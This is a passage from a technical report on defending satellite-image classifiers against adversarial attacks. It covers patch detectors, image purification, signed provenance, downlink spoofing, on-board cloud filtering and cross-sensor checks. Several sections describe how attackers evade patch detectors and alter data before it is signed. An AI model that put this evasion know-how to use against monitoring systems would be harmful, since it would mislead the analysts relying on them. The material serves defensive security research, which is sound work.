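Most patches made the attack detectable. On average, the patches were easier to find than the vehicles had been without them, although the vehicle score is stricter because it also requires telling vans from trucks. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier to find.

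The two black-and-white patches are the exception, and an attacker needs only one patch that escapes detection. One of them lowered the vehicle score to 0.25, the lowest of all 24, and the patch finder scored only 0.13 on it. The finder scored 0.80 on a coloured patch of the same size and opacity, so neither explains the failure. Van Etten suggests that the finder failed because its training patches were coloured. But two of those patches were grey, judging by the names he gave them, and the finder did well on several new grey ones, so something else about the pattern probably mattered too.

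In this case, the software missed an opaque black-and-white square on a car, which a person would easily see.

### Photographs of printed patches

Van Etten pasted all his patches into stored images. The best test on printed patches used photographs taken at ground level. For *APRICOT* (2019), Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues printed 60 patches, each about 25 centimetres across, designed to make object detectors report things that weren't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers used their phones to take 1,011 pictures of the patches in public places, from many angles and distances.

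Braunegg and colleagues trained a patch detector on everyday photographs with patches digitally pasted in, then tested it on 873 photographs of printed patches. Its average precision was 94%, and it found 98% of the patches when allowed up to 100 candidate boxes per photograph. Printed patches lack the seam that digital pasting leaves, so this result makes it less likely that such detectors rely only on that seam.

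As a control, Braunegg and colleagues trained a second patch detector on squares and circles of random noise, with no adversarial pattern. It did almost as well as the first on the printed patches, with 94% average precision and 98% recall. Shape, colour and texture were apparently enough, so the tool finds conspicuous stickers whether or not they would fool a model. Most of its confident false alarms were colourful, strongly textured objects.

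Only 38% of the printed patches caused a false detection in Faster R-CNN, the most easily fooled of the three object detectors, and only 11% produced the object the attacker had chosen. The 98% therefore includes many failed attacks, which an operator has less need to catch.

Patch size is another reason for caution. A typical patch filled about 2% of a 12-megapixel photograph, or some 240,000 pixels. The 2-metre decal that Shrestha and colleagues designed would cover 44 pixels in an image from a good commercial satellite. Nobody seems to have tested a patch finder on printed patterns that cover so few pixels.

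### Patches that look natural

The patch detectors above work well on conspicuous patterns, so an attacker might choose a less conspicuous one. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests this on pictures of pedestrians, using a benchmark of 94 patches and 94,000 images. It compares 11 defences, most of which try to find the patch and erase or neutralise it.

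The table shows how four of the attacks performed against NAPGuard, a defence that locates patches. The first two attacks produce conspicuous patterns, and the last two use generative models to make patches that resemble natural pictures. The score is the object detectors' average precision in finding the pedestrians. The last column shows how well the area NAPGuard marked overlapped the real patch.

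| Attack | Score without defence | Score with NAPGuard | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 33.9% | 74.4% | 65.2% |
| T-SEA | 36.6% | 79.2% | 77.2% |
| GNAP (natural) | 73.5% | 81.3% | 10.6% |
| DM-NAP (natural) | 71.2% | 74.0% | 35.0% |

NAPGuard located the natural patches much less accurately, but those patches also did much less harm. With no defence, the object detectors still scored above 70% against them, about twice their score against the conspicuous patches. This makes NAPGuard's lower accuracy less alarming. The comparison shows that weak attacks are hard to find, but not whether a natural patch as effective as T-SEA would be equally hard to find.

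Zheng and colleagues traced the difficulty to the training data. They measured about as much fine detail in natural patches as in the other type, although other researchers had blamed a lack of it. The two types differed in the overall distribution of their patterns. Retraining NAPGuard on the larger collection, which includes natural patches, raised its score from 71% to 86% against DM-NAP and from 52% to 73% against a type of patch left out of the training. So a natural look helps mostly against a detector trained on too few natural patches.

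Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them from 3 to 9 metres. Defences that had worked in digital tests generally worked on the prints too. The main exception was PAD, one of the best in the digital tests, which tended to mistake people for patches and erase them from the image. The equivalent error in satellite imagery would be erasing real aircraft, which would make the aircraft count too low.

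### Comparing outputs before and after filtering

Other attack detectors don't look for a pattern at all. They run the model $f$ twice, once on the image $x$ and once on a filtered copy $g(x)$, and measure how much the output changes:

$$s(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(g(x)) \rVert_1$$

The filter $g$ might be a slight blur or JPEG compression. A slight blur should not change the label of an ordinary airfield image, so $s$ stays small. A digital perturbation often depends on exact pixel values, and if the filter disturbs them, the label may change back from "runway" to "airplane". The tool flags any image for which $s$ exceeds a threshold.

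This method should do worse on physical attacks. A pattern designed to withstand distortion from the air and the camera will often withstand a mild filter too. The model then makes the same wrong prediction with and without the filter, so $s$ stays small and the tool doesn't flag the image. This is the best technical argument for Ghamisi and colleagues' claim, though they don't make it.

The evidence for it is mixed. FogFool, the simulated fog attack, withstood smoothing much better than two digital attacks did. But Sun, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection*, found the opposite with a simulated cloud. Their attack adjusts a cloud mask $M$ and an exposure map $E$, which brightens or darkens the scene beneath:

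$$\hat{x} = x \odot E \odot (1-M) + M$$

The optimiser may change each mask value by at most 0.03, or about 8/255, and each exposure value by at most 0.06. The target was DAFNet, a model that outlines the most prominent objects in an aerial image. The table shows its F-measure, a combination of precision and recall similar to F1. The two digital attacks were projected gradient descent and VMI-FGSM, a many-step version of the fast gradient sign method. Both changed images that already contained ordinary simulated cloud.

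| Image | Unfiltered | After JPEG | After cleaning by a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud | 0.825 | 0.791 | 0.832 |
| Adversarial cloud | 0.257 | 0.623 | 0.818 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.138 | 0.521 | 0.778 |
| VMI-FGSM | 0.133 | 0.271 | 0.534 |

Compression barely changed the score under ordinary cloud but more than doubled it under adversarial cloud. A tool that compared the outputs before and after compression would therefore have a good chance of flagging the attack, though Sun and colleagues didn't build one, and an average score may not show changes in individual images. VMI-FGSM resisted compression far better, so in this test a purely digital attack would have been harder to catch than the weather-like one. Looking like weather evidently doesn't make a pattern robust, and FogFool may have withstood smoothing so well because of its repeated blurring.

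Tools that monitor the model's confidence have a different weakness. They can only score objects that the model has detected, so they miss a patch that makes an aircraft disappear. But they can catch patches that cause false detections. Braunegg and colleagues repeated the last steps of the object detector's calculation with parts of the network switched off at random, and measured how much the predicted category varied. This effectively separated the 273 false detections caused by printed patches from more than 4,000 others.

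Label statistics may help detect attacks on radar classifiers. Xu and colleagues report that digital attacks on these classifiers produced wrong labels concentrated in a few classes. An operator who suddenly receives many reports of one vehicle type might check them more closely.

### Cleaning the image instead

The last column of the table shows a defence called purification, which is meant to remove the attack from the image before the model processes it. Sun and colleagues trained a network on pairs of attacked and clean images to reconstruct the clean one. It restored DAFNet's score under adversarial cloud almost to its level under ordinary cloud, and the figures for ordinary cloud suggest it does no harm when there is no attack. A second version of the network did a little better against adversarial cloud but lowered the score for ordinary cloud from 0.825 to 0.775.

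The cleaning network was trained on the adversarial cloud but not on the digital attacks, so its results on the digital attacks better indicate how well it works in general. Those results range from good to mediocre. The attacker also optimised the cloud against DAFNet alone. An attacker who knew about the cleaning network could optimise against both.

Yu and colleagues clean images without any examples of attacks. They train a diffusion model, a type of generative model, on ordinary remote sensing images only. To purify an image, the method first mixes it with random noise $n$:

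$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,n$$

A smaller $\bar\alpha_t$ means more noise. The model then removes the noise step by step and fills in what such a scene normally looks like. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the scene. Yu and colleagues choose the noise level automatically by testing which one produces images with overall statistics closest to those of clean images.

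The method works best on faint perturbations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a perturbation of 8/255 is about a third as strong as the noise and will mostly disappear in it. A painted square that differs from its surroundings by 0.5 is five times as strong as the noise, so the diffusion model will probably reconstruct it as part of the scene. Adding enough noise to hide the square would also hide the aircraft.

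Successful purification also has a security drawback, because the model gives the right answer and nobody learns that someone tried an attack. To detect attempted attacks, an operator has to compare the model's outputs before and after cleaning. This makes the purifier another filter $g$, with the same difficulty that the outputs for some ordinary images also change.

### Why most alarms would be false

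Rare attacks cause the same problem for software as for analysts. Suppose that one image in 10,000 contains an attack. The attack detector flags 95% of attacked images and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones, which would be a very good result on most benchmarks. Out of a million images, 100 contain an attack, and the tool catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary images. The probability that a flagged image really contains an attack is

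$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0094$$

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. At five minutes each, an analyst would need about 840 hours to check the alarms from the million images, and would probably stop looking closely after the first few hundred false ones.

In a test where half the images contain an attack, the same tool's alarms would be right 99% of the time, so results on balanced benchmarks look much better than what an operator would see in practice. Every photograph in the APRICOT test contained a patch, so the test's average precision doesn't measure how often the patch finder would raise an alarm on pictures without one.

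For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Two detectors in series could in theory achieve this. If the second had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 real attacks and 100 false alarms would remain. But the mistakes may not be independent, because the same features of a scene can trigger both detectors. Braunegg and colleagues found that foliage set off a tool that flags textures it can't reconstruct, and colourful objects set off their patch finder. A market with bright awnings might set off both detectors every time the satellite passes.

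Running the detector only where attacks are more likely is more promising. If one in 100 images of a military airfield contained an attack, nearly half of the alarms there would be real at the original error rates. But this would leave the operator with little protection elsewhere.

### What a fair comparison needs

None of these experiments compares physical and digital attacks on equal terms. The natural patches in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark show the most common problem, which is that an attack may be hard to find because it barely does anything. What an attacker cares about is the chance of fooling the model without raising an alarm:

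$$P(\text{fooled, no alarm}) = P(\text{fooled}) \times P(\text{no alarm}\mid\text{fooled})$$

An attack that fools the model 80% of the time, with an alarm in 90% of those cases, succeeds undetected 8% of the time. One that fools the model 20% of the time, with an alarm in half of those cases, succeeds undetected 10% of the time. Researchers should adjust both attacks until they fool the model equally often, then count alarms only among the successful attacks.

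Both attacks should also be tested on the same scenes. Within a few minutes, a drone could photograph a parked vehicle bare, with a printed pattern, and with a plain tarpaulin of the same size as a control. The researchers would add the digital perturbation to the bare photograph. Because the camera would photograph the printed pattern on the vehicle itself, the image would have no editing artifacts from pasting the pattern in with software.

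When testing a detector, the number of ordinary images matters as much as the number of attacks. In *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026) say that remote sensing lacks good datasets of manipulated images, and offer a prototype with 30 manipulated and 30 authentic ones. The manipulations include copied-in objects and areas filled in by AI but not adversarial perturbations, though the format would suit a comparison of attacks. Each image comes with a mask of the altered area and details of how the satellite recorded it, so researchers can check whether detection depends on the viewing conditions. But 30 authentic images are far too few to measure false alarms. Even if a detector raised none on those 30, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above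 one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 ordinary images with no false alarms.

Finally, tests should assume that the attacker knows the attack detector. Zheng and colleagues redesigned patches to evade each defence, and many defences failed. The method from *Segment and Complete* (2021), which marks patches pixel by pixel and removes them, was easy to bypass. So was one that looks for abrupt changes between pixels, because the attacker only had to make the patch smoother. PAD held up well, but it takes about 30 seconds per small image, or nearly a year for a million images on one machine. Two other defences look for signs that a patch apparently needs to work, such as unusually strong activity inside the model. When Zheng and colleagues suppressed those signs, the patches lost much of their effect.

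Knowing the detector probably helps a digital attacker more than a physical one, because the digital attacker can run a copy of it on the finished image before releasing it. Someone who paints a roof learns whether the pattern evades the detector only after the satellite has passed, if at all. A fair test would give both attackers the same knowledge and number of attempts, and make the physical attacker finalize the printed pattern before the camera records it.

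## What integrity checks miss, and how to secure the pipeline

An integrity check raises almost no false alarms, unlike an attack detector, because it tests the file and not the scene. It therefore can't catch a physical attack such as a painted roof. How much digital tampering it misses depends on where in the imaging chain the file is signed.

### From a hash to a provenance record

The simplest integrity check uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length (384 bits for SHA-3-384). Changing a single pixel value by one step changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Anyone who has the original hash can hash the received file and compare the two.

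A hash on its own protects against accidents better than against intruders, because someone who can replace the file can often replace the hash too. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys, one secret and one public. In simplified form, a satellite that uses the common RSA method calculates

$$h = H(x \,\|\, m), \qquad s = h^{d} \bmod n$$

Here $x$ is the image, $m$ is its metadata (such as the time and position), $H$ is the hash function and $d$ is the secret key. The satellite sends the signature $s$ along with the image. The recipient hashes whatever arrived, $x'$ and $m'$, and uses the public key, $e$ and $n$, to test whether

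$$s^{e} \bmod n = H(x' \,\|\, m')$$

An intruder can easily calculate the hash of an edited image, but can't produce the matching $s$ without $d$.

Crosby and Brenning (2022), in *On Trusting Third-party Satellite Data*, designed a signing device for satellites whose operators the customer doesn't fully trust. The device reads each raw frame directly from the image sensor, adds readings from its own clock and motion sensor, and signs everything before the satellite's computer can access it. Each image's metadata also includes the hash of the previous one, so a missing image leaves a visible gap in the chain.

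Few customers want the raw frame, though. Software has to correct its brightness and fit it to a map, which changes nearly every pixel value and invalidates the signature. Crosby and Brenning suggest either doing this processing inside the signing device or leaving it to the customer. Processing in orbit has become more realistic since then. *The ESA Φsat-2 mission* (Albani, Melega and Longepe, 2026) reports that Φsat-2, a shoebox-sized European satellite, calibrates its images, aligns their bands and works out their location on board.

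Another solution is to record every change. C2PA (2025), a coalition that sets standards for digital media, defines provenance as the facts about the history of a piece of content. In its system, a camera or program records assertions about what it did, such as capturing or cropping the image. It gathers these into a signed claim and binds everything to the file. Whoever edits the file next adds a new signed entry. A customer could use this record to trace a finished map back to the raw frame.

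Work is under way to apply this to satellite images. OGC, a standards body for geographic data, has explored signed credentials that let users verify the sources of a derived product. ESA's *SITH* describes a demonstration service that checks satellite data at each stage and rates the providers' reliability.

C2PA's *Content Credentials* specifies that trust in a provenance record depends on the signer. Crosby and Brenning point out that the standard doesn't try to establish whether the recorded facts are true. An intruder who controls a ground computer that calibrates images and holds a valid signing key can therefore alter an image and still give it a valid signature and an ordinary-looking history.

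### What a valid signature covers

The table shows which attacks leave the signature valid, assuming that the attacker has not stolen the key.

| Attack | Signed at the sensor | Signed after ground processing |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern painted on a roof | Valid | Valid |
| Laser light or radio interference in the sensor | Valid | Valid |
| Edit by a compromised on-board computer | Broken | Valid |
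| False signal on the downlink | Broken | Valid |
| Edit during ground processing | Broken | Valid |
| Edit in the customer's archive | Broken | Broken |

Ghamisi and colleagues' claim is therefore correct for integrity checks. A physical attack always passes them because the sensor recorded the altered scene, while a digital attack passes only if the attacker changes the image before it is signed or steals the signing key.

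An attacker can alter data before it is signed. *Silent Subversion* (2026) describes a test in which a rogue component in a satellite's software replaced the readings of a star tracker, a navigation sensor. The false readings arrived in correctly formatted packets, and the operator's display looked normal. A signature added after the data passed through that component would have certified the false readings.

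If nobody signs the images or checks the signatures, both physical and digital attacks pass. Adding signatures makes only digital attacks harder.

Crosby and Brenning recognise that signing does not rule out a staged scene. They list a real, unobstructed view among their requirements for a trustworthy image, and note that staging is a risk whenever the operator doesn't control the whole scene, "which is always the case in remote sensing".

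They propose a test for part of this problem. A ground team points a light at the satellite, choosing its colour, brightness or position at random, and then looks for the same light in the signed image. If it appears, the sensor has a real view of the Earth and isn't receiving fabricated images. The test can't detect a physical attack such as a painted roof, because the sensor records the paint as accurately as it records the light.

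### False data on the downlink

Signatures are much more useful against an attacker who drowns out a satellite's radio signal with a false one. This is a digital attack because it happens after the sensor has recorded the image, even though the attacker never breaks into a computer.

In *Firefly*, Salkield, Köhler and colleagues (2023) studied what such an attack could do to NASA's fire maps. The maps relied partly on the satellites Terra and Aqua, which send their data unencrypted so that scientists can set up their own receivers. Salkield and colleagues altered the infrared readings in archived data from the 2015 Californian fires, then ran the data through the same software that NASA used. In one test the software reported fires that had never existed, and in another it reported none of the real ones.

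The experiment was done in a laboratory without transmitting anything, so it shows what the software would accept but not how easily an attacker could overpower the signal at a real antenna. The software runs plausibility checks, such as whether a fire is hotter than its surroundings and isn't on water. The false fires passed these checks, which makes them a poor substitute for authentication.

If the satellite signed its data, the receiver would reject the forgery. The signature would also have to cover the time, or an attacker could transmit a genuine image from last year. But operators can rarely add signatures to a satellite that is already in orbit. Even JPSS-2, an American weather satellite launched in 2022, has no authenticated downlink, according to Salkield and colleagues.

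For these satellites, they recommend measures on the ground. Several stations can compare the data they receive, so an attacker must deceive all of them. Stations can also use a signal's arrival time to work out where it came from, or identify a satellite's transmitter by its small imperfections. *SATversary* (2025) reports that a model can use such a radio fingerprint to detect false signals even from transmitters it wasn't trained on. But an attacker who alters the stored fingerprints can repeatedly get false messages accepted. None of these measures helps against a painted roof, because every station receives the same genuine recording of it.

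Official guidance was slow to cover this link. Salkield and colleagues found in 2023 that government regulations and reports, including advice to American operators of commercial imaging satellites, focused on commands and on connections inside the satellite. Guidance on cryptography is more specific. Crosby and Brenning chose key sizes that met the National Security Agency (NSA) standard for sensitive American government systems. The NSA has since begun to phase out RSA because a large quantum computer could break it, so a satellite built to last 15 years needs a signing method that its operator can replace from the ground.

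### When the satellite decides what to send

Signatures and attack detectors cannot help with an image that never reaches the ground. About two thirds of the Earth is under cloud at any time, so satellites can save a lot of transmission capacity by discarding cloudy images. ESA's *Cloud mask from Φ-sat-1* (2020) describes how Φ-sat-1, the mission CloudScout was designed for, filtered its images and sent down only the usable parts. The cloud pattern that Du and colleagues designed exploits this filtering, because when an image is falsely classified as cloudy, the satellite deletes it along with the evidence of the attack.

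Its successor, Φsat-2, shows how a mission can avoid this. ESA's *New satellite demonstrates the power of AI for Earth observation*, published at the 2024 launch, contrasted it with satellites that send down everything, including clouds. According to ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images* (2025), the team decided during commissioning to give users the calibrated images as well as the on-board models' results. By March 2026, Albani and colleagues were describing cloud detection as a way to decide which data to send first, and their outline of operations includes downloading the raw data. ESA made the calibrated images available to help developers, not for security. Still, a wrongly delayed image is much better than a deleted one because someone can still examine it.

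Other satellites check for clouds before they take the picture. CogniSAT-6 tilts its camera 40 to 50 degrees forward, which gives it 60 to 90 seconds to analyse the scene before it passes overhead, as Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft*. If the scene is cloudy, the satellite cancels the picture, according to NASA. The technology was still being tested when JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) appeared, but Chien and colleagues report that the Japanese satellite GOSAT-2 already steers its main instrument around clouds in routine operations. If such a system mistakes a clear scene for a cloudy one, it never takes the main image, and the only possible evidence is the forward-looking picture, if the satellite keeps it.

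A satellite could also send a description instead of an image. YAM-9 carries a vision-language model that can write one. In ground tests, the model correctly categorised 88.2% of about 7,960 images, but it had analysed only two live pictures in orbit when ScienceAlert's *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* reported on it. *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (2026) predicts that such models will take over more tasks in orbit. If a satellite sent down only the sentence "no aircraft on the apron", an analyst would have no image to check it against.

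Crosby and Brenning's chain of hashes would partly help. If the signing device hashes every frame before the cloud filter runs, ground operators receive the hash of a discarded image and know that the image existed. But clouds cover two thirds of the Earth, so most missing images would have been discarded because of real cloud rather than an attack.

Sending a thumbnail of each discarded image would be more useful. A thumbnail with a tenth of the width and height has 1% of the pixels. If a satellite takes 100 pictures and discards 67, their thumbnails would add about 2% to the data it sends for the other 33. The cloud pattern would still be 10 pixels wide, and the clear land around it would show that the image should not have been discarded.

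Even a log of the verdicts would reveal something, because clouds move and paint doesn't. If a desert site is cloudy on 20% of passes, the chance of five cloudy verdicts in a row is

$$0.2^{5} = 0.00032$$

or about one in 3,000. Bad weather can last for days and an operator may watch thousands of sites, so some innocent runs will occur. A weather satellite image from the same hour would settle most of them.

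### Comparing the image with the world

Checking whether the scene itself is honest takes a second source of information. The table lists six candidates.

| Compare with | Could expose | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another date | New patterns, and edits to one file | Low if an archive exists | The attacker leaves the pattern until it looks normal; roof repairs cause alarms |
| Another sensor, such as radar | Paint and patches that fool only the camera's model; edits to one file | A second order or a second satellite | The object moves between passes, or the attacker adds radar reflectors |
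| Another angle | Flat decoys, painted clouds, patterns made for one view | A second pass, or a satellite that can turn quickly | The pattern works from both angles |
| Another band | Patterns that match the terrain only in visible light | Low if the camera records the band | The attacker matches more bands; crops and damp soil also change |
| Calibration records | Laser light, interference and faulty processing | Regular pictures of known targets | Ageing sensors drift too, and paint leaves the calibration intact |
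| Ground reports | Any pattern that people can see | Someone near the site | Nobody has access, or the report is late or false |

Comparing pixels between dates is a poor way to detect a faint digital perturbation, because the seasons and the sun's angle change an image by far more than 8 brightness steps. Comparing the model's outputs between dates works better. If the model found an aircraft on Monday and labels the same spot "runway" on Tuesday, either the aircraft has left or one of the labels is wrong, and an analyst can usually tell which by looking at the image.

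A second angle is useful because it reveals height. When a satellite looks at an angle $\theta$ from vertical, the top of an object of height $z$ appears shifted along the ground by

$$\Delta = z\tan\theta$$

At 30 degrees, the top of an aircraft's tail, 12 metres above the ground, shifts by 6.9 metres, or 23 pixels at a GSD of 0.3 metres, while a silhouette painted on the tarmac doesn't shift. The same shift can expose a patch that hides a real aircraft, because it reveals an object 12 metres high where the model detected nothing.

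Comparing pictures taken from two angles would also expose the painted cloud pattern. Seen at 45 degrees, a real cloud 2 kilometres up appears 2 kilometres away from the ground directly beneath it, while a pattern painted on the ground doesn't shift. CogniSAT-6 already takes the forward-looking picture needed for this check. But a false cloud detection in that picture would cancel the second one, so the satellite would still have to photograph some of the scenes it had classified as cloudy.

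Radar is the most independent of these checks on an ordinary camera, since paint that changes a vehicle's colours has little effect on its echo. The drawback is that the two models will often disagree without any attack. Suppose that each misses 10% of ordinary vehicles, independently of the other. They will then disagree about

$$2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$$

of them. If a patch makes the camera's model miss a vehicle 90% of the time and leaves the radar's model unaffected, they will disagree about 82% of patched vehicles. That is a large difference, but if one vehicle in 10,000 has a patch, only about one disagreement in 2,200 involves a patch.

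These alarms are less wasteful than an attack detector's, though. In half of the alarms without an attack, the camera's model has missed a real vehicle, and the analyst who investigates corrects the count. An operator might therefore find the comparison worth paying for even if nobody ever attacks.

### Making the model harder to fool

Operators can also strengthen the model itself. Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process:

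$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each training image, the inner step looks for the perturbation that most increases the current model's loss. The outer step then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to give the right answer despite the perturbation. If the inner search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as standard training.

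Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Faint noise with a bound of 8/255 changes each pixel value by at most 8 steps, while an opaque patch may change it by 200, so a model trained only against the noise is not prepared for the patch. To defend against patches, the developer has to place optimised patches in the training images, preferably blurred and shrunk as a satellite would record them. In its 2025 guidance on attacks against machine learning, the American standards institute NIST counts adversarial training among the few defences that have held up, but warns that it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

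In a software test by Du and colleagues, doubling the size of their cloud model protected it far less than adding bands, which gave it more information about the scene. They enlarged the model in two ways and designed a new pattern against each version. The original pattern had fooled the original model in 81% of test images. The new patterns fooled the version with wider layers in 62% and the version with extra layers in 75%.

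An ensemble runs several models and combines their answers. If a patch fools each of two models 50% of the time and their failures are independent, it fools both only 25% of the time. But models of the same type tend to share weaknesses. Attacks transferred poorly between convolutional networks and transformers in Mei and colleagues' benchmark, so pairing one of each is probably better than pairing two of the same type. Running both doubles the computation, which matters most on a small satellite.

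Analysts can focus their review on the places where an attack would be most useful to the attacker. Suppose a model finds nothing in 1,000 images a day and an analyst has time to open 20 of them. If the analyst picks at random, each image has a 2% chance of review. If 40 of the images show sites where the model normally finds aircraft, picking only from those raises their chance to 50%. The operator should still have a few images reviewed at random, because an attacker may choose a site where nobody expects an aircraft.

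### One vehicle, from order to report

Suppose an agency uses satellite images to count lorries at a depot. Ten are parked there, and the owner has covered the roof of one with a printed pattern measuring 13 by 2.5 metres, or about 43 by 8 pixels at 0.3 metres per pixel. This example assumes that such a pattern works from orbit, which no published trial has shown.

When the agency orders a picture for Tuesday, a rival customer could interfere without hacking anything. *Infiltrating the Sky* (2024) simulated attackers who placed legitimate high-priority orders to push other customers' data out of the limited downlink, which delayed some images and deleted others. A log in which every order must end in an image or an explanation would reveal the loss. Crosby and Brenning doubt that hiding objects from satellites is very feasible, because an adversary rarely knows exactly when a satellite will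 take a picture. But the lorry's owner doesn't need to know the time or interfere with orders, because a printed roof cover can stay on all week. The agency's best precaution is to order a radar image from another company for about the same time, without announcing it.

On Tuesday the camera records all ten lorries, and the signing device signs the frame. The signature is valid because nobody altered the frame. If an intruder had instead erased the tenth lorry on a ground server, checking the signature would have exposed the edit before anyone counted the lorries. The printed pattern passes this check, so the first chance to catch the attack is the radar image, which shows ten large metal objects.

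The image then passes the cloud filter, and the object detector finds nine lorries. If the system shows the analyst only a small crop around each detection, the tenth lorry may not appear on the screen. A rule that compares the count with the radar image, or with Monday's count of ten, would prompt the analyst to open the whole scene. Usually a lorry will simply have driven away, but this time the analyst would see a strangely patterned rectangle in the row of parked vehicles.

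Without that rule, the agency reports nine lorries. A provenance record can link the number to the signed image and to the version of the model that counted the lorries, and every entry will be correct. The report should also state whether a person checked the count. Weeks later, a gate log or a witness may indicate that there were ten. The agency can then reopen the image, find the pattern and search its archive for roofs with similar patterns, if it kept the images in which its model found nothing.
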